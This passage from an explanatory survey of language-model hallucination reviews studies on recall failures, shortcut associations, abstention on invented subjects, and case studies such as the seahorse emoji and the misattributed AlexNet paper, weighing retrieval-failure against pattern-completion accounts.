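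Still, a fact counts as "not known" even if the model fails only the direct or only the reverse questions about it. Among the encoded facts that GPT-5 did not know directly, it failed only the direct questions for 23%, only the reverse questions for 52%, and both for 26%. It could therefore answer questions about roughly three quarters of these facts in one direction but not the other. Someone who simply asks for the bassist will get the right answer more often than the overall figure suggests.

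A long passage may also help a model guess. The passage about Love and Money gives the city, the year, the style of music and the names of the other three founders, which leaves few well-known bassists as candidates. The researchers used a language model to screen out facts that were easy to guess, but a comparison with a model trained on text without these facts would be a better check.

The passage test is itself a completion task, and both accounts predict that the model will complete the passage but get the short question wrong, so the test does not favour either. On the retrieval-failure account, the model has stored Paterson's name, but a short question fails to retrieve it. On the pattern-completion account, the passage contains many cues that raise the score of "Bobby Paterson", and a short question contains fewer. The results establish that when a model gives a wrong answer, its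 weights often contain enough information for the right one. The researchers graded answers without analysing which wrong ones the models gave, so the results don't show what determines the wrong answer.

### Knowing the facts and choosing the wrong person

A model can even recall the relevant facts separately and then fail to use them together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors with what they call a latent key-task model. A key is a feature of the prompt, such as a phrase, and a task is what the model has learned to do with it. For a prompt *z*, the probability of an answer *y* is a weighted average over all pairs of keys and tasks:

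*P*(*y*|*z*) = Σ *P*(*k*, *t*|*z*) · *P*(*y*|*z*; *k*, *t*)

For example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models answer "walk", which usually suits such a short distance, but the car wash is useless without the car.

Let *π* be the frequency of a pair in the training data, with the subscript *s* for the shortcut and an asterisk for the correct pair. Their theorem then gives the odds of the wrong answer as at least about

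(*π*(*k*_s, *t*_s)/*π*(*k*\*, *t*\*)) · (*P*(*y*_s|*z*; *k*_s, *t*_s)/*P*(*y*\*|*z*; *k*\*, *t*\*))

As in the formula from *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a frequent wrong association can outweigh a rarer right one. But the theorem makes the strong assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the balance between the two pairs. It also assumes that only these two pairs matter, that each leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and that the shortcut is at least as confident as the correct pair. It therefore describes what happens if a model ignores a decisive clue in the prompt. Only experiments can show whether models do this. A more general version allows the prompt to have a limited influence.

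Their test, TrapQA, contains 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each gives the two names and a description that fits both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In the researchers' illustration, a model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein for a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. They also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. The error rates were:

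| Model and setting | All questions | Both separate answers right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
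| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% |

The models were clearly more likely to make errors when they lacked one of the facts. But they usually had both, so between 36 and 80% of their errors occurred on questions where both separate answers were right. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore compare the candidates when given the information. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with the others.

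Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models preferred famous names. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 with high thinking got 8.2% of these questions wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. General prominence therefore cannot explain the errors. The researchers suggest that the errors come from specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an award or institution, though they could not count these associations in the models' unpublished training data.

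These errors don't come from missing facts, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude invented answers that result from missing knowledge. Their questions allow only two names as answers, so a model can't invent a third or abstain. When the model knows both facts, its errors are closer to associated hallucinations, in which a strong link leads to the wrong answer. The errors were also hard to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, detectors that used hidden states reached AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66 on the full set of questions, and those that used uncertainty reached 0.53 to 0.58.

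### Rewording the question until a right answer appears

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reword questions to sort wrong answers by whether the model can recall the fact. They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded models needed outside knowledge or retraining. Most of these, 11% of the total, had not checked whether rewording the question would remove the error.

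The researchers put each question in up to 30 wordings, with several instructions and five decoding settings. If any combination produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people readily answer the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If no combination produces the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If none does but the model expresses doubt at least once, they classify the question under expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

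They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. With ten wordings per question, the shares of the original errors were:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

A single extra instruction thus moved nearly nine tenths of the confabulations out of that category. The models could be led to express doubt about most of the questions they could not answer in any wording. This supports the narrower retrieval-failure account, on which the model has some sign that a fact is missing but does not act on it. However, one doubtful reply among many attempts was enough for the new label, so the 4% does not mean that the models would abstain reliably. The table also does not show how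 many correct answers the models would lose under the same instruction.

The semantic illusions have a similar weakness. For a typical question in this group, the right answer appeared in only 17% of wordings for Gemma and 13% for Llama, and some of those right answers may be lucky guesses. In the earlier group, 12% of people were born in the capital. If the model guessed again for each rewording according to those frequencies, at least one of ten guesses would be right 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰) for a person born in the capital, even if the model had learned nothing about that person. Lucky guesses are much less likely when the answer is an unusual name.

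Kim and colleagues call their confabulation rate an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because rewording the question might still elicit the answer. Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, since they can cause absent facts to be counted as semantic illusions. The share of each kind of error also depends on how the researchers selected the questions, so it does not estimate how common that error is in everyday use.

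Correction methods based on uncertainty fixed 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations, while methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed about 20% of confabulations. We would expect this if many confabulations involve facts the model has not stored, but it could also happen because questions the model gets wrong however they are worded are harder.

### Questions with no learnable answer

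To avoid doubt about what a model has stored, researchers can ask it for something it cannot have learned. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that, when uncertain, weaker models tended to repeat themselves, while larger and more extensively trained ones tended to hallucinate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested whether deployed models now abstain instead. They wrote 3,000 questions, a quarter of them about invented people, organisations, places, concepts and works, and another quarter about events after the models' training cut-off. The rest were about obscure but real facts or a value the researchers had removed from a short document.

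They put these questions to 14 models in early August 2026, without search or reasoning. A program sorted the answers into four classes: abstentions, hedged answers, and correct or false answers without a caveat. Some of the results for all 3,000 questions were:

| Model | Abstained or hedged | False answer without a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% |
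| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 63% |

For questions about invented subjects alone, Şenol and colleagues report combined scores from 0.106 to 0.932. The score gives a weight of 0.75 to the share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged, and 0.25 to a measure of how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, so the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, must have abstained or hedged on at least 91% of these questions ((0.932 − 0.25)/0.75), and the worst on at most 14% (0.106/0.75). By the program's count, the worst model made up an answer without any caveat on at least 86% of them.

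The program exaggerated this contrast. Two people independently classified 560 of the answers. Compared with the final human labels, the program underestimated how often models abstained or hedged by about 14 percentage points on average. It underestimated this less for the Claude models than for the others, which widened the gap between them. The four Claude models still had the highest combined scores under the human labels.

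Differences this large are hard to explain by what the models had stored, since no model can store a fact about a subject that does not exist. They fit the earlier evidence that post-training largely determines whether a model acts on unfamiliarity, although the study did not examine training. A model could also abstain often because it declines too many questions in general, but the researchers checked for this only in the document test. There, the models abstained or hedged in 96.6% of cases when the value was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was restored, so they were not declining indiscriminately. The researchers did not compare the invented subjects with real people or places in this way.

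Models that did well on invented subjects also did well on events after the cut-off (correlation 0.95). Questions about recent events often contain familiar names, so detecting unfamiliar names probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. The models that did well may abstain more readily in general, or they may detect that the particular answer is missing. Scores on the incomplete documents showed no clear relation to either of the other scores. Nova Pro scored highest on those documents but came tenth on invented subjects, so recognising a gap in a text seems to be partly a separate ability.

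In each of four pairs of models from the same family, the newer model had the higher combined score. The average gain was only 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, and four pairs are too few to establish a general trend. Several of the tested models are small or old, and the strongest current systems usually reason before they answer, which may change how often they abstain. The scores also do not record what answers the models invented, so they cannot show whether those answers are statistical attractors.

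## Case studies of single hallucinations

Benchmark scores are rarely published with the wrong answers. Four well-documented cases include both the question and the invented answer, and in three of them researchers also examined the network's internals.

### Andrej Karpathy and the AlexNet paper

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced the image-recognition network AlexNet. Karpathy was not one of its authors. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model apologised and named no paper.

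For Batson, two features that seem to mark unknown names promoted the "can't answer" features, much as they had for Michael Batkin, and none of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model hallucinated, and stronger steering increased the effect. For Karpathy, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any steering, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Substantially inhibiting them made the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model declined to answer.

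Weak recognition can be enough to change such a decision. In the invented example with four sports, lowering the apology's score by 4 cut its probability from 88% to 12%. Lowering the score by 2 would cut the probability to 49%, so the model would answer about half the time.

The narrower retrieval-failure account explains well why Claude answered at all. Pattern completion explains the title, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the AlexNet paper is one of the field's most famous. But his own papers were very probably in the training data, so Claude more likely learned this fact poorly or failed to recall it than never saw it. Karpathy also co-authored another well-known paper whose title begins with "ImageNet", so Claude may have started on a correct title and continued with a more common one. However, the researchers traced why the model answered, not how it chose each word of the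 title.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" does not report whether another prompt would elicit one of Karpathy's real papers. The model's refusal after its recognition features were inhibited shows that recognizing the name contributed to its answering, but does not show what it had stored about his papers. Batson has published papers too, so the two prompts differ in how familiar the name is to the model, but not necessarily in whether the training data contained an answer.

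### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character and emoji, has never included a seahorse emoji. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a post on X on 6 September 2025 showed ChatGPT failing to recognise this, and people began to try other models. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* quotes a reply in which Claude Sonnet 4 stated that the emoji exists, produced a unicorn emoji, corrected itself, produced a wave and corrected itself again. The reply still concluded that the seahorse emoji was "definitely" in the standard. In a sample answer from SeahorseBench, Kimi K2 produced a unicorn and then a horse three times before stating that there is no seahorse emoji.

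Theia Vogel examined this behaviour in a 2025 blog post, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, using the logit lens, the common name for Geva and colleagues' method of reading token scores from intermediate hidden states. According to Vogel, the model forms a hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", just as it would combine "crab" with "emoji" for an emoji that exists. In Brian Huang's explanation, reproduced in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025), the output layer then compares the hidden state with a stored vector for each token. There is no vector for a seahorse emoji, so a related emoji, such as a fish, gets the highest score.

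In simplified form, if *s* is the part of the hidden state for "seahorse", *e* the part for "emoji" and *u*(*t*) the stored vector of token *t*, the score is

*z*(*t*) ≈ *u*(*t*) · *s* + *u*(*t*) · *e*

Suppose that the "emoji" part adds 3 to every emoji, and that the "seahorse" part adds 4 to the word "seahorse", 2 to the fish emoji, 1.8 to the horse emoji and nothing to the car emoji. The fish then has a probability of 43%, the horse 35%, the word 16% and the car 6%. If a seahorse emoji existed, it would score 7 and have a probability of 76%. (Many models write an emoji as several tokens, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the idea.)

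The same explanation accounts for the corrections. The model's hidden state can represent a seahorse emoji while the model computes the scores. The model processes the fish emoji as input only after the software has appended it to the text, and "Wait, no" then becomes a likely continuation.

The logit lens provides limited evidence for this. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the lens to study the language in which models reason, treats the results as suggestive, not causal. A stronger test would replace the "seahorse" part of the hidden state with a "crab" part and check whether the model outputs a crab emoji. The combined state also doesn't show that the model represents the seahorse emoji as real, because the model might form such a state for any emoji a user requests.

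We therefore need a separate explanation for why models claim that the emoji exists. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, offers two. Many people hold the same false belief, so the models may have learned it from their training text. Or people and models may generalise in the same way, because Unicode includes so many other sea animals. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes discussions on Reddit and TikTok in which some people were very sure they had seen the emoji. This is evidence that people make the error, but it doesn't show that models needed such text to make it too. One could test this by asking models about other plausible but nonexistent emoji that nobody claims to remember. If they affirmed those just as often, generalisation alone would be enough to explain the error.

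The models also invented supporting details. The software company Opper runs polls that put the same question to several models. In its poll *is there a seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 gave the code U+1F99F and the year 2018. Unicode assigns that code to the mosquito emoji, which was introduced in 2018. In a separate Opper poll, also titled *is there a seahorse emoji*, Grok 4.20 dated the seahorse emoji to 2017, and in Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, Claude Opus 4.5 dated it to 2020 before retracting its claim. These models all claimed that the emoji exists but gave different dates, as we would expect if a shared regularity supports the claim and no stored fact supports the date.

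Newer models do better, but not reliably. All five models in Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, including GPT-5.4, correctly answered no. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, only Mistral Large answered yes. Grok 4.20 answered no in that poll but yes in another. Kimi K2.5 also claimed in Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji* that the emoji exists. The polls are undated and include only a few answers from models that are no longer the newest, so they can't establish a trend.

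Pattern completion explains both the claim that the seahorse emoji exists and the fish emoji. There was no seahorse emoji to retrieve, but a model could have retrieved the fact that none exists. The Unicode Consortium rejected a proposal for one in 2018, and Emojipedia states that it has never existed. A model that had learned this and still answered yes would have failed to recall it. Correct answers have also become harder to interpret. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and had information about the blog post on the phenomenon, so a correct answer may now come from text about the failure rather than from any sign that the emoji is missing.

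### Adam Kalai's birthday and dissertation

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his dissertation, without web search:

| Model | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
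| DeepSeek-R1 | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

All the titles and years are wrong. Kalai completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so GPT-4o named the right university but was off by one year.

The only evidence here is the model's answers, because nobody measured hidden states or token probabilities. The three different birthdays are evidence against a strong preference for one date, but three samples can rule out only a very strong preference. If one date had a probability of 50% and the rest of the probability was spread thinly over the year, three samples would still all differ about half the time. At 80%, they would all differ only about 10% of the time. The answers are therefore compatible with a moderate preference for 1 January, which many databases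 use as a placeholder for an unknown birthday.

Each of the three dissertation titles came from a different model with different training, so they provide no evidence about how much a single model's answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. Any of the three models might have repeated its own title every time.

The dissertation answers reveal more than the birthday answers about what the models had learned about Kalai, since knowing his field doesn't help in guessing his birthday. All three titles concern machine learning or algorithms, the subjects he works on, and all three universities are famous for research. If the models had relied only on the question asking for a dissertation title, we would expect a mixture of fields. They apparently used something they had learned about his work and filled in the rest from what such titles usually look like.

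According to the retrieval-failure account, DeepSeek-V3 had some sign that it lacked the date but did not act on it, despite an explicit instruction. This is possible, but it is only a guess without examining the network's internals. The dissertation case may also differ from the birthday case. University catalogues and later papers list dissertations, so the title was probably in the training data and the models either learned it too weakly or failed to recall it. Kalai's birthday might have appeared once or not at all.

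### Elon Ganor answered as Elon Musk

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe a prompt about Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur and photo artist who founded several companies. The model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". They argue that the description activated associations between terms that often occur together in training text, and that these associations moved the hidden state towards Musk over successive layers.

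To support this, they drew a map of words for each layer in two steps. First they applied the logit lens to the hidden state from which the model predicts its answer, and kept the words with the highest scores. In the final layer, words associated with Musk dominated. They then drew arrows between the words. For each word *v*, they found the prompt token whose own hidden state gave *v* the highest score, replaced that token with an unrelated one and ran the model again. The strength of the arrow from *v* to another word *w* is

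Ω(*v* ⇒ *w*) = *P*(*w* | original prompt) − *P*(*w* | altered prompt)

Bhatia and colleagues call this causal tracing, but their intervention changes the prompt, not the concept *v*. Suppose that "founder" and "technology" both trace back to the prompt word "entrepreneur", and that replacing this word lowers the probability of "Musk" from 60% to 35%. The arrows from both concepts to "Musk" then have a strength of 0.25, as does the arrow from any other concept traced to that word, even one that has no influence on the answer. The probability may also fall just because the replacement makes the sentence odd. The layer matters only for choosing the words and the token to replace, because the researchers always measure the effect on the final output. The arrows can therefore show that a prompt word affects the answer, but not that one concept inside the network activates another.

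The paper's other evidence does not close this gap. Errors had a correlation of −0.863 with a score for how well the hidden state fits the intended reading. The score is the share of the hidden state's similarity to the listed words that goes to words that fit the context. But the researchers computed it from the final layer, whose hidden state directly determines the answer, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. Most of the test questions also concerned ambiguous words, such as whether a trunk in a forest is a car part, and a model that gets these wrong is misreading the prompt rather than missing a fact.

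Language models acting as judges gave the method's explanations an average score of 0.71, against 0.59 for the next best method. The judges saw the prompt, the answer, the correct label and the explanation, but not the network's internal states, so an explanation could score well by naming a plausible clue whether or not the network had used it. Bhatia and colleagues warn that the maps can create an illusion of understanding and need corroboration.

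Musk is a prominent answer, and pattern completion describes the error well. Retrieval failure is also possible, because the model may have stored something about Ganor that a stronger association overrode, as may have happened with Sarita Adve's election. Bhatia and colleagues did not count how often the description occurs with either man in the training data. They also did not disturb the hidden state to see whether it returned towards Musk, so "attractor" fits this case only in the statistical sense. If the prompt contains Ganor's name, blocking attention to it would show whether the name had any effect. Adding a "photo artist" direction to the hidden state would directly test one of the proposed associations.

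### The cases against the five questions

| Question | Karpathy | Seahorse emoji | Kalai | Ganor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can another prompt bring out the right answer? | Not reported | Sometimes, but a yes-or-no question is easy to guess | Not in three attempts at the birthday | Not reported |
| Does the wrong answer depend on the subject? | Probably, as the paper is from his field | Yes, many of the emoji are related animals | Titles probably, birthdays unknown | Probably on his description, less clearly on his name |
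| Do repeated samples agree? | Not reported | They vary | Birthdays differ, titles not tested | Probably, given the high probability of "Musk" |
| Is there a sign of unfamiliarity? | Yes, and it can lead to a refusal | Only shown after the wrong emoji appears | Not measured | Not measured |
| Is the wrong answer prominent? | Yes | Not counted | Not obviously | Yes |

The wrong answers in the Karpathy and Ganor cases are famous, but these cases don't show that most hallucinations are attractors in the statistical sense, because people don't collect hallucinations at random. Many readers know that Karpathy did not write the AlexNet paper, and anyone with a phone can look for a seahorse emoji. Hardly anyone would notice a wrong birthday for a private person, and those who did would have little reason to post it.

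The bias can be large. If 100 of 1,000 invented answers named something famous, and people noticed and shared 20% of these but only 1% of the others, they would share 20 famous answers and 9 obscure ones. Famous answers would then make up 69% of the known cases but only 10% of all cases. Researchers who need a clear illustration have a similar reason to prefer Musk to an unknown entrepreneur. The question about Kalai's birthday avoided this bias because he could check the answer himself, and it produced three dates that nobody would otherwise remember. To estimate how often invented answers name something famous, researchers have to choose the questions before they see any answers, then count all the wrong answers.
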